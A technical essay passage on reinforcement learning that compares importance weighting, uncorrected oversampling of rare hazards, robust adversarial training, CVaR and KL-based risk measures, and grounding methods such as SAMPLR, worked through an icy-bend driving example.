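To study how weights change the speed of learning, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small image network to recognise four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network took 183 steps to tell the two rare digits apart. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it took about 70. They then analysed a simplified network in which the common classes have *R* times as many examples as the rare ones. Without weights, the last distinction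 the network learns takes √*R* times as long as the first. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of frequency, the last distinction takes at most √2 times as long as the first, however large *R* is.

The same mathematics implies that when ice appears at its natural frequency of one in a thousand, features that distinguish one icy situation from another take about 32 times as long to learn as features of clear roads. When ice is oversampled to a tenth of the samples and given a weight of 0.01, they take about 330 times as long. So in this model, the network learns about the hazard more slowly with corrected oversampling than with no oversampling. The model is a two-layer linear network fitting a fixed set of examples, so the figures shouldn't be taken literally, but they suggest that the worry about slow learning is reasonable.

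The second worry, raised by Byrd and Lipton (2018) in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, is that a network may end up ignoring the importance weights. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had almost vanished. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82 per cent of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78 per cent). The effect also faded when the language model BERT was trained to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning, but this took over 100 passes, when three or four are typical.

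A large network can classify every training example correctly. After that, it can still lower the usual training loss, cross-entropy, by scaling up its outputs, which makes it more confident. As the outputs grow, the examples closest to the boundary between the classes dominate the loss, and the boundary settles as far from them as possible. Its position then depends on where the examples are and no longer on how much weight each one has in the loss. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this.

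One of Byrd and Lipton's experiments closely resembles corrected oversampling. They removed some of the images of one animal, then gave images of the other animal less weight in training to compensate. The network still favoured the animal with more training images. If an agent's network behaved like this, the correction would fade as training went on, and the agent would drift back towards the caution that uncorrected oversampling produces.

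Later work has narrowed the claim. Byrd and Lipton themselves found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, restored some of the importance weights' effect, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, found the same. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) traces the problem to losses that shrink exponentially as the network grows more confident. With losses that shrink more slowly, the importance weights keep their influence.

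*Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studied the common practice of retraining only a network's last layer, where there are usually more examples than parameters. Weights work there, but they have to be stronger than the class frequencies suggest. If the rare class makes up a fifth of the data and there are five examples per parameter, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is 7, rather than the 4 that the frequencies suggest. With the same class balance and fewer than two and a half examples per parameter, no weight is strong enough. The theory covers a simple kind of data, but tests on photographs of faces and vehicles showed the same pattern.

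All of these experiments were on classification. An agent estimating values has a different problem, because two approaches to the bend that look identical can end in returns of 10 and −990. No network can fit both, so it learns an average that depends on the weights. The weights should therefore keep their effect for hidden hazards, where the agent most needs the true odds. For visible hazards, the network can separate the cases and the weights may well lose their effect, but this does little harm because the right response doesn't depend on the odds.

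The network could memorise accidental details of particular trips, such as the position of a cloud, and so separate cases that ought to look the same. Byrd and Lipton saw something similar when they mislabelled 5 per cent of their images. The network memorised the wrong labels, and the weights still had little effect. Memorising is harder when a simulator keeps producing fresh trips than when an agent trains repeatedly on a small store of old ones.

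### Sharing the emphasis between sampling and weighting

A trainer can give an event more influence by sampling it more often, multiplying its gradient, or both. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared these options while training language models to solve mathematics problems. The model attempts each problem several times and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On hard problems the rare event is a success. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, eight attempts will all fail 43 per cent of the time, and under the usual method the model learns nothing from a group of identical results.

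Their objective deliberately favours hard problems, giving each a weight of one divided by its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The weight can enter in three ways:

- Sampling only: the number of attempts is proportional to 1/pass rate, and the gradient has no extra weight.
- Gradient weight only: every problem gets the same number of attempts, and the gradient is multiplied by 1/pass rate.
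- The mix: both the number of attempts and the gradient weight are proportional to 1/√(pass rate).

All three options give the same total emphasis, so they differ only in noise and in how they allocate computing time. Xiong and colleagues rejected the second option without reporting a test of it. They argued that if every attempt at a hard problem fails, its gradient is zero, so giving the problem a large weight has no effect.

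In tests of the other two methods, sampling only and the mix, the average reward across problems was similar when each problem counted once. But the average across all attempts in a batch eventually fell under sampling only. The gap between the two averages depends on the covariance between a problem's number of attempts and its reward, which is strongly negative when the hardest problems get most of the attempts. For example, two problems with pass rates of 0.04 and 0.64 have an average pass rate of 0.34. Sampling only gives the harder problem 16 attempts for every one at the easier problem, so the batch average is 0.075. The mix gives the harder problem four attempts for every one at the easier problem, so the batch average is 0.16.

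Part of the mix's advantage on batch-level reward therefore comes from which problems are in the batch, since a batch full of hard problems scores lower even if the model is just as good. Xiong and colleagues think that sampling alone gives too many attempts to the hardest problems and too few to the easier ones. That is plausible when the budget is fixed, but the similar averages across problems suggest that this imbalance had done little harm to the model's ability by the end of the test.

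Their noise calculation is a better argument for the square root. When the gradient has the full 1/pass rate weight, the number of attempts affects only the variance, and the best number is proportional to √((1 − pass rate)/pass rate). For hard problems, this is close to 1/√(pass rate). The gain in practice was small. One model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 46.5 per cent on four test sets with the mix, and 46.1 per cent with the standard method at eight attempts per problem.

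## The case for leaving hazards oversampled

Corrected training gives the best policy for whatever probabilities the trainer specifies. Many researchers distrust those probabilities because a simulator's friction, weather and traffic are only estimates. They would rather have an agent that does tolerably well when the estimates are wrong, so they train it in harsher conditions than they expect and don't correct for the difference. The usual references are two methods from 2016 and 2017, one that trains the agent on the worst cases in each batch and one that trains it against an opponent.

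### Training against an opponent

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats every error in a simulator as an extra force. If a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the extra friction acts on a robot's foot like a push against its direction of motion. A robot that can withstand any push up to a certain strength should therefore also withstand simulator errors whose effect is about that strong.

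Their method, RARL for short, trains two neural networks together. The protagonist controls the robot. The adversary applies forces at points the engineer selects, such as the feet of a walking robot. At every time step both networks receive the state and choose an action. Whatever reward the protagonist earns, the adversary gets the negative of it. Training then alternates between two phases until the results settle:

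1. The trainer freezes the adversary and trains the protagonist for a number of iterations, in episodes where the adversary keeps pushing.
2. The trainer freezes the protagonist and trains the adversary for a number of iterations to push in ways that lower the protagonist's reward.

The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist trained against a fixed one could overfit to its particular pushes. Some of the pushes the adversary finds are not obvious. In a task where a moving cart must keep a pole upright, the adversary learned to push in the direction the cart was already travelling, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would have been easier to handle because the cart could have slowed down.

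Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated tasks, training 50 agents per task from different random starting points. With no adversary present, RARL's best agent got 7 per cent more reward than the best conventionally trained agent on a running robot and 8 per cent more on a walking one. It matched the conventional agent on the pole task and got about 1 per cent less on the other two. When they changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction, the RARL agents generally kept more of their reward.

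These results are good evidence that practice against an adversary builds skill. They are weaker evidence about how much an agent should give up to avoid a hazard it cannot see, because the robots could observe their own positions and speeds and so respond to a push as soon as it took effect.

RARL does not correct for how rarely a robot would meet its adversary's worst-case forces in real use. Pinto and colleagues defend this by arguing that training for average reward assumes a known distribution of conditions, and that policies trained that way are likely to fail under other conditions. They aim instead to improve conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In their account, giving the adversary more force amounts to choosing a smaller α, and giving it none amounts to ordinary training. They also warn that very large forces make learning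 unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can prevent the robot from ever completing the task.

### Training on the worst tenth

The other method, *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016), appeared a few months earlier and needs no second network. It starts from a distribution over possible robots with different masses, joint damping and floor friction. In each iteration, the algorithm draws 240 robots, runs the current policy once on each, ranks the results and updates the policy using only the worst fraction, ε. When ε is 0.1, it trains on only the 24 worst runs. This oversamples the cases the policy currently handles worst by a factor of ten, and the algorithm does not reweight the data to correct for it.

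A small ε from the start made learning unstable. Updates that mostly punish failure discourage the exploration an untrained policy needs in order to find anything that works. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the runs for the first 100 iterations and only the worst ones for the next 100. They then tested a one-legged hopping robot across a grid of physical settings:

| Training | Average return | Tenth percentile of returns |
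|---|---|---|
| One robot with average settings | 1710 | 414 |
| All sampled robots (ε = 1) | 3224 | 1354 |
| Worst tenth (ε = 0.1) | 3063 | 2848 |
| Worst twentieth (ε = 0.05) | 2889 | 2633 |

Training on the worst tenth reduced the average return by 5 per cent and more than doubled the tenth percentile. That is a good tradeoff for anyone who cares about bad outcomes. It is also more relevant to hidden hazards than the RARL results, because the policy does not receive the robot's mass or friction as an input. Training on the worst twentieth gave a lower average and a lower tenth percentile than training on the worst tenth. The 5 per cent drop does not measure the loss in deployment, though, because the test grid covered the settings evenly rather than in proportion to how often a real robot would have them.

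Rajeswaran and colleagues describe their distribution over robots as a subjective belief, and they update it with data from the real target. In one experiment, the target robot was far from any that were likely under the initial belief. By alternating between updating the belief and retraining, the algorithm reached a good policy after 11 episodes on the target, while learning from scratch would have taken more than 20,000. EPOpt therefore adds deliberate pessimism to a distribution that is also meant to be accurate.

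Selecting the worst runs does not remove the need to oversample. If a trainer ran EPOpt on the icy bend at the true frequency of 0.001, about four in five batches of 240 trips would contain no ice, and the worst tenth of such a batch would be no different from the rest.

### What followed

Both methods are now baselines for newer ones. Researchers have proposed many fixes to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, mostly to its training. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) explains that the adversary can learn faster than the protagonist, which makes its disturbances too aggressive and the training unstable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the main remedies, including stability conditions from control theory, schedules that gradually strengthen the adversary, and methods that adjust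 its strength during training.

To address this, Wu and colleagues make the adversary hold back when the robot is already close to falling. On a running task, this gave higher and steadier returns than training against an adversary that ignored the robot's condition. Training against an adversary that attacked harder when the robot was in trouble gave much worse results. This fits the earlier point that practice on a hazard builds skill only if the agent has a way to escape.

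In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) directly compared the two older methods on a drone that had to follow a path while carrying a load on a cable. In the harder test, the load and the cable were both twice the largest size used in training, and the random disturbances were twice as strong. Their method, RAPO, samples more often from the simulators where the current policy does badly, but limits how far the mix of simulators can shift from the original.

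| Method | Error in ordinary conditions (cm) | Error in harder conditions (cm) | Crashes in harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| RARL | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Domain randomisation | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

Domain randomisation draws the simulator's settings from a broad range and trains on them without correction, so it is the closest of these methods to uncorrected oversampling with a fixed training frequency. It crashed less often than RARL or EPOpt and lost less precision in ordinary conditions. But these differences are weak evidence. The crash rates are based on 20 flights, though rates of 12 and 16 per cent are impossible with exactly 20. The errors also exclude flights that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed most look more precise than they were. All four alternatives still did better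 than standard training in the harder conditions, and RAPO did so while performing almost as well in ordinary ones.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* alternates between training the car and training its adversary, and reports fewer crashes in its tests.

### Oversampling as a change in the stakes

RARL and EPOpt both change the agent's objective. Uncorrected oversampling does too, and for the icy bend we can work out the new objective exactly.

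Compared with driving slowly, driving fast gains 2 on a clear road (10 instead of 8) and loses 998 on ice (−990 instead of 8). In a simulator with training frequency *q*, the average advantage of driving fast is

(1 − *q*) × 2 − *q* × 998.

The agent drives fast if this is positive. Multiplying it by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is always positive, cannot change the agent's choice, and gives

(1 − *p*) × 2 − *p* × *k* × 998, where *k* = [*q*/(1 − *q*)] / [*p*/(1 − *p*)].

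This is the average advantage of driving fast at the true frequency, except that the loss on ice is multiplied by *k*, where *k* is the odds of ice in the simulator divided by the odds on the road. At a training frequency of 0.1 the odds are 1 to 9, and at a true frequency of 0.001 they are 1 to 999, so *k* is 999/9 = 111.

An agent trained without correction at *q* = 0.1 therefore makes the same choice as a correctly trained agent whose extra loss from driving fast on ice is multiplied by exactly 111. This factor would be the same for any rewards. The earlier figure of about a hundred came from matching the value of driving fast, −90, rather than the choice. The result holds only if the car's actions do not affect where the ice is and a slide has no consequences beyond the bend.

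Seen this way, uncorrected oversampling is a coherent objective that the agent may be pursuing perfectly well, so any objection has to be to the objective itself. The specified rewards justify slowing down on 499 clear trips, at a cost of 2 each, to avoid one slide. The rewards implied by oversampling justify slowing down on about 55,000. A developer might accept that, since the harm from a serious crash could well exceed the cost of 499 slightly slower trips.

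### A limit on how far the odds can move

CVaR offers a more established justification for inflated odds. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) showed in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that an agent that optimizes only for its worst outcomes is also planning for the most damaging errors in its model of the world, within a limit.

Imagine an adversary that can change the probability of every outcome, with two restrictions. The new probabilities must add up to 1, and no outcome can become more than 1/α times as likely as it really is. The ratio in the second restriction is the altered probability divided by the true one, the inverse of the weight in corrected training. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the general result:

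CVaR at level α = the lowest average reward the adversary can produce within these limits.

To make the average as low as possible, the adversary raises the probability of the worst outcome to the limit, 1/α times its true probability, then does the same with the next worst, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. The outcomes with raised probabilities have a total true probability of α, since α × (1/α) = 1, and all better outcomes get probability zero. The average under the new probabilities is therefore the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, which is the definition of CVaR.

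On the icy bend with α = 0.1, the adversary can make ice at most ten times as likely, so it raises the frequency from 0.001 to 0.01. The rest of the probability goes to clear roads, and driving fast is worth

0.01 × (−990) + 0.99 × 10 = 0.

Driving slowly is still worth 8, so the agent slows down. At other levels of α, the adversary raises the frequency to 0.001/α, which makes driving fast worth 10 − 1/α, or 8 when α = 0.5. An agent that evaluates policies by the worst half of their outcomes is therefore indifferent between the two speeds on this bend, and an agent that uses any smaller fraction drives slowly.

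The adversary makes a hazard certain if its true frequency is at least α. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives an example with α = 0.1 in which a bad transition that has a true probability of 0.1 happens every time.

Uncorrected training at *q* = 0.1 fits this scheme exactly. With α = 0.01, the adversary can make ice up to a hundred times as likely, so it sets the frequency to 0.1, and driving fast is worth −90. On a single bend, then, uncorrected training gives the correct average result for the worst hundredth of fast trips, and its value is wrong only as an estimate of the average over all fast trips.

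CVaR also lets a trainer specify precisely how much to distrust the simulator. If they estimate that ice occurs once in a thousand trips but think the true rate could be ten times higher, setting α = 0.1 gives the policy with the best guaranteed average, a guarantee that corrected training doesn't provide.

### A price on moving the odds

The adversary can face a penalty that grows as it moves further from the true distribution, instead of a strict limit. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, under the altered distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the altered probability to the true one. It is zero when the two distributions match.

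The adversary now minimises the average reward plus a temperature τ times the KL divergence. Suppose the car drives fast and the adversary is raising the frequency of ice a little at a time. Each small increase lowers the average reward at a constant rate of 1,000 per unit of frequency. It raises the penalty at a rate of τ times the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is the factor *k* from before. The adversary stops when the two rates are equal:

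τ × ln *k* = 1000, so *k* = e^(1000/τ).

In general, the adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(−reward/τ) and rescales so that the total is 1, which makes bad outcomes more likely. A low temperature τ reduces the penalty for changing the probabilities, so the adversary shifts them further towards bad outcomes, while a high temperature leaves them almost unchanged. The adversary in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* has the same form, but it starts from a model of ordinary traffic instead of the true odds of ice.

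A training frequency of 0.1 requires raising the odds by a factor of 111, which gives a temperature of 1000/ln 111, or about 212.

The value of driving fast under this objective includes the penalty. With ice at 0.1, the average reward is −90 and the KL divergence is

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) = 0.367.

Multiplying this by the temperature adds about 78, so the risk-adjusted value of driving fast is about −12. Uncorrected training gives −90 because it uses the adversary's odds but leaves out the penalty, which raises the value more the further the adversary shifts the odds. The value with the penalty included is the entropic risk measure. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) extends the equivalence between a penalised adversary and a risk measure to tasks with many steps.

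The agent slows down whether driving fast is worth −12 or −90. With a milder adversary, the penalty can change the choice. At a temperature of 1,000, the adversary raises the frequency of ice only to about 0.0027. A trainer who set the simulator to that frequency and left out the penalty would find driving fast worth 7.3 and teach the car to slow down. With the penalty, driving fast is worth 8.3, so the car should keep its speed. The risk-adjusted choice changes at a temperature of about 795.

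Kim and Sreenath use a third version, in which the adversary has a fixed budget of KL divergence and pays no penalty within it. With a budget of 0.367, it again raises the frequency of ice to 0.1, and driving fast is worth the full −90. Setting all three adversaries to produce the same training frequency shows how they compare:

| Adversary | Setting that raises ice to 0.1 | Value of driving fast | Setting at which the choice flips |
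|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the ratio (CVaR) | α = 0.01 | −90 | α = 0.5 |
| KL budget | 0.367 | −90 | 0.0004 |
| KL penalty | temperature 212 | −12 | temperature 795 |

Kim and Sreenath also point out that a common shortcut exceeds the budget. Some methods sample several possible next states and train on the worst one as if it were certain. On the bend, this would mean ice on every trip, with a KL divergence of ln 1000, or 6.9, about 19 times the budget.

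### Adversaries that respond to the agent

CVaR and the KL objectives all assume an adversary that reacts to the policy, but a fixed training frequency does not. In the earlier detour example, oversampling only the ice sends the car to a detour where floods are three times as common as ice is on the bend. A CVaR adversary with α = 0.01 responds to whichever route the car takes, raising the probability of ice to 0.1 if it takes the bend and the probability of a flood to 0.3 if it takes the detour. The bend is then worth −90 and the detour −290, so the agent correctly prefers the bend.

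*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* makes a related argument against having engineers choose a fixed set of hard scenarios in advance. As a driving policy improves, its remaining failures become rarer and occur in different situations, so a fixed set keeps testing it on problems it has already solved.

An adversary that responds to the car can make training oscillate. Suppose the car and the adversary with temperature 212 take turns to respond fully to each other. While the car drives fast, the adversary sets the frequency of ice to 0.1, and the car learns to slow down. Once it is slow, ice no longer affects its reward, so the adversary returns the frequency to 0.001 to avoid the penalty. Driving fast is then worth 9, so the car speeds up again. If the adversary must set the frequency before it knows the speed on a given trip, the game is stable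 only when the car drives fast on about 15 per cent of trips and ice appears at 0.002, the break-even frequency. Kim and Sreenath list such oscillation among the faults of adversarial training. A fixed training frequency avoids it, which is a practical advantage of simple oversampling.

The theoretical guarantees for these methods are also weaker than they may seem. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* proves that the average reward on real roads is at least the average reward against the adversary, minus a margin that grows with the square root of the KL divergence between the adversary and ordinary traffic. The margin also grows steeply with the length of the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, it exceeds the largest possible value unless the divergence is below about 0.00005, so the guarantee is usually empty for realistic adversaries. Experiments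 are then needed to show whether the agent does better on real roads.

### Long trips

On a trip with many bends, uncorrected oversampling is much harsher than CVaR at the α that makes the two equivalent on a single bend. Take a hundred bends, each with ice at a true frequency of 0.001. Training at 0.1 puts ice on ten bends in the average trip. Maximising the CVaR of the whole trip with α = 0.01 instead prepares the agent for the worst 1% of trips, which average about 1.5 icy bends. For the worst fraction of trips to average ten icy bends, α would have to be about one in 60 million billion. The oversampled simulator corresponds to an adversary whose allowance for making ice more likely is renewed at every bend, rather than shared across the trip.

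Applying CVaR to a whole trip has a different flaw. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* explains that the method of Chow and colleagues carries the adversary's limit from step to step. If the adversary makes ice at the first bend certain, it gives a clear bend zero probability. When the car then finds the bend clear, the method removes the limit, and the car prepares for the worst possible outcome at every remaining bend. This extra caution doesn't improve the worst trips, because the car is no longer on one of them. The proposed fix is to maximise ordinary expected reward in such situations, which leaves the CVaR unchanged.

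Grand-Clément describes another compromise, called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", in which the adversary can alter the odds only a few times per episode. If it can raise the probability of ice to 0.1 on one bend out of a hundred, always driving fast is worth 99 × 9 − 90 = 801, just above the 800 for always driving slowly. With two such bends, that falls to 702. An engineer can discuss and defend the number of alterations allowed. With an oversampled simulator, nobody sets the equivalent number, which depends on the length of the trip.

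### The exchange rate nobody chose

A training frequency chosen to supply enough ice also fixes how bad the agent takes a slide to be. What *q* = 0.1 implies about slides then depends on the road:

| True frequency of ice | Factor implied by training at 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,111 |

In the same simulator, a slide counts as a hundred times worse on the safest of these roads than on the most dangerous. No sensible view of a slide's harm would vary in that way.

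The force limit in RARL has a similar defect. Pinto and colleagues say that a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller α, but they give no way to convert a force into a value of α, so an engineer cannot tell how pessimistic a given force limit is. The problem is common in robust training. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that developers usually choose the weight on robustness to distorted sensor readings by trying several values, then keep it fixed throughout training. They propose stating the worst-case performance the agent must reach and letting the algorithm adjust the weight until the agent reaches it. On the bend, a developer could require the worst tenth of trips to average at least 5, a figure that others can dispute directly. Driving fast averages 0 on those trips, so the car would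 have to slow down.

A trainer who wants uncorrected oversampling to express a deliberate attitude to risk can choose the training frequency accordingly. To count slides five times, the trainer would set it to 5*p*/(1 − *p* + 5*p*), or about 0.005 on this bend. But this requires knowing the true frequency *p*, and uncertainty about *p* was one of the main reasons for not correcting. With a reliable *p*, the trainer could just as well use the weights and explicitly multiply the loss from slides by five.

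One defence of uncorrected oversampling does not require knowing *p*. Suppose the trainer can say only that ice appears on at most one trip in ten. The worst case for a fast car is then a frequency of 0.1, so training at that frequency without weights is the correct robust training for that belief. The training frequency is now a claim about the road, which the trainer can test against trip records. If ice appeared on 10 per cent of trips, the chance of 28 clear trips in a row would be only about 5 per cent. After 300 clear trips, the same reasoning lowers the upper limit to 0.01, which still favours driving slowly. After 3,000, the limit is 0.001, which is below the break-even point, so the car can drive fast. Rajeswaran and colleagues do something similar when they revise their distribution of robots after each round of real data. A trainer who leaves *q* at 0.1 whatever the records show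 can no longer justify it by uncertainty about the road.

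## Practising rare hazards while keeping the true odds

Grounding, the third option, gives the agent extra practice on a hazard without teaching it false odds. It relies on a proof by Jiang and colleagues of when the hazard's frequency in training affects the best policy. The icy bend example is enough to show how the proof works.

### When the training frequency matters

Call everything the agent has observed so far its history. For the car, this might be the camera images from the approach and the grip of the tyres so far. After a given history, driving fast is worth

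(chance of ice) × (reward on ice) + (chance of a clear road) × (reward on a clear road),

where both chances take the history into account. The two rewards are the same however often ice appears, so the training frequency can affect the decision only through the chances.

Bayes' rule gives those chances. The posterior odds of ice after a history are the prior odds multiplied by how many times likelier that history is with ice than without. Training with an ice probability of 0.1 instead of 0.001 multiplies the prior odds by 111, the factor *k* from the calculation of the stakes. It therefore multiplies the posterior odds by 111 too, whatever the car has observed.

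If the history settles whether there is ice, the odds are already zero or infinite, and multiplying them by 111 changes nothing. The best action is then the same at any training frequency. If the history leaves some doubt, the agent acts on odds that are 111 times too high. Jiang and colleagues prove the harmless case for any number of hidden factors, provided that every situation that can occur in the world also occurs in training. A simulator with ice on every trip would break that condition, because the car would never learn to drive on a clear road. (The published proof contains a small slip about the probability of the history, which Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, corrected without changing the result.)

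Most real hazards are neither fully visible nor fully hidden. Suppose there is frost on the verge on nine icy trips in ten, and on one clear trip in a hundred:

| What the car observes | True chance of ice | Chance of ice in the simulator | Best speed on the real road | Speed the car learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 8.3% | 91% | Slow | Slow |
| No frost | 0.01% | 1.1% | Fast | Slow |

Oversampling does no harm on frosty trips, because the car should slow down anyway. On the other 99 per cent of real trips, the car should drive fast but learns to drive slowly. A car that slowed down only in frost would average about 9.9 per trip, while the car trained in the oversampled simulator averages 8.

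*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) proves that ambiguity does not hurt an agent's performance if and only if a single action is best in all the states consistent with its observations. For example, a car may be unable to tell ice from spilled oil but should slow down for both, so the trainer can change the mix of ice and oil freely.

Whether oversampling a hazard is safe depends on what the agent knows or remembers when it acts. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a small example with two decisions in a row. A condition holds one time in ten, and the agent can see it when making the first decision but not the second. Raising its frequency to nine times in ten leaves the best first decision unchanged but reverses the best second one. An agent trained at the higher frequency earns 0.55 on average in the original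 task, where the best policy earns 0.95.

### Two ways to ground an agent

Jiang and colleagues developed grounding for curricula, which are training schemes that keep choosing new situations for the agent as it improves. Their simpler remedy, naive grounding, lets the curriculum choose everything except the hidden factor, which the simulator always draws from its true distribution. On the icy bend, the trainer could make the bend sharper or the traffic heavier, but ice would still appear on one trip in a thousand. The agent would learn the right odds but get no extra practice on ice.

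In some tasks that loses nothing, because the hidden factor affects only the final reward and there is nothing to practise. For tasks where the hidden factor changes what happens along the way, as a slide does, Jiang and colleagues propose a second remedy, Sample-Matched Prioritized Level Replay (SAMPLR).

SAMPLR builds on a curriculum method called Prioritized Level Replay. A level is one complete setting of the simulator, such as a track with its patches of ice. The method stores the levels with the highest estimated regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the most it could have earned. In the version SAMPLR uses, the agent also tries random new levels so that the method can decide which to store, but it learns only from the stored ones.

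While the agent trains on a stored level, SAMPLR does the following at each step:

1. The main simulator runs the stored level, including whatever ice it contains, up to the current moment.
2. A second simulator copies the car's exact physical state. It then redraws everything the car has not yet encountered from the true odds, given the history so far.
3. The agent chooses an action, and the second simulator returns the reward and the next state. The agent learns from these.
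4. The main simulator carries on with its own ice, and the process repeats.

Suppose the main simulator puts ice on the bend in one trip out of ten. As the car approaches, nothing in its history reveals the ice, so the second simulator puts ice there only once in a thousand times, and the car learns that driving fast is worth 9. It keeps driving fast, so it slides on one trip in ten. Once it slides, its history confirms the ice, so the second simulator always includes it and the car learns to steer out of the slide. In 10,000 trips, the car practises about 1,000 slides, compared with about 10 if ice appeared at its true rate of one in a thousand.

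An agent that can use its whole history can practise rare hazards more often than they really occur and still learn the right policy, as long as what follows each history comes at the true odds. The agent can choose the best action after each history separately, so changing how often a history occurs doesn't change the best action after it.

Jiang and colleagues also compare SAMPLR with off-belief learning, a method for training programs to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Programs that train together tend to develop private codes, so off-belief learning trains each one as if its partner's past moves came from a fixed, known policy. SAMPLR treats the curriculum as the partner and trains the agent as if the ice had occurred naturally, rather than in levels chosen for their difficulty.

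### A guarantee for the rare cases

Training at the true frequency can at best bring an agent close to the best *average* result. An agent within 0.5 of the best average on the icy bend could still lose 500 more than necessary on every icy trip, because only one trip in a thousand is icy. In a second theorem, Jiang and colleagues prove that an agent trained with SAMPLR is within the same small margin on every level, including the rare ones.

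The theorem assumes that the curriculum has found the levels where the agent's regret is greatest and that the agent has nearly mastered them. Jiang points out that the theory behind the underlying curriculum method does not guarantee that training ever reaches this state.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show how an agent can fail on rare cases under the weaker, average guarantee. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse could see the whole maze, so by the argument above it was safe to make the unusual mazes, with the cheese elsewhere, more common. With random sampling, the mouse went to the corner wherever the cheese was, until the unusual mazes made up about 10 per cent of training. A second task needed a similar share and a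 third about 1 per cent. In the corner task, every regret-based curriculum they tested taught the mouse to go to the cheese when only 1 per cent of the mazes supplied to the curriculum were unusual, because the curriculum replayed those mazes more often.

### Redrawing compared with weighting

In methods that learn one step at a time, weighting outcomes by likelihood ratios and redrawing them at the true odds give the same target on average. Weighting keeps the icy outcome that the simulator produced but reduces its influence a hundredfold. SAMPLR replaces that outcome with one drawn at the true odds, which has full influence.

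Redrawing avoids two of the problems with weights. There are no ratios to multiply over a long trip, and no small ratios for a neural network to learn from slowly or ignore. But SAMPLR needs a much more capable simulator, while one-step weighting needs only the two frequencies.

Redrawing also brings back the noise that oversampling was meant to reduce, because the agent again sees ice only once in a thousand times when it learns how fast to approach the bend. If the hidden factor has only a few possible values, the second simulator can remove this noise simply by running the step with each value and averaging the results by their true odds. Here, it would run the step with and without ice and get 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−990) = 9. Jiang and colleagues draw a single outcome instead, which is adequate in their driving test because ice is much more common there.

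Some of the bias may also remain. The learning algorithm in their experiments adds up the agent's prediction errors over several steps, and the later steps take place on the main simulator's road, which has extra ice. Those later errors average out to zero once the agent's value estimates are accurate, but they may not while the estimates are still poor.

According to Jiang and colleagues, SAMPLR is meant to produce a policy that does well on every level that could occur, while the weighted method OFFER is meant only to maximize expected return in one environment. They did not test the two methods against each other.

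### Apples and bananas

In the first of their two experiments, an agent plays a game where it crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open the locked doors between them, and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit gives a reward in each level, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is correct in 70 per cent of levels and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is correct in the other 30 per cent and gives 10. Always choosing the banana therefore gives an average reward of 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, compared with 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for the apple. The apple is the better choice only if it is correct in more than about 77 per cent of levels (10/13), so a curriculum that raised its share from 70 to 80 per cent would reverse the best choice.

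Jiang and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million steps and ran each method ten times. The agent trained on randomly drawn levels plateaued at an average of about 1.0, and the agent with an uncorrected curriculum did worst. With naive grounding, the curriculum could still introduce more rooms as the agent improved, but the apple was still the correct choice in 70 per cent of levels. That agent got through more rooms than the others and learned to choose the banana whenever it reached the end. SAMPLR would have been equivalent to naive grounding here, since the hidden factor affects only the last reward.

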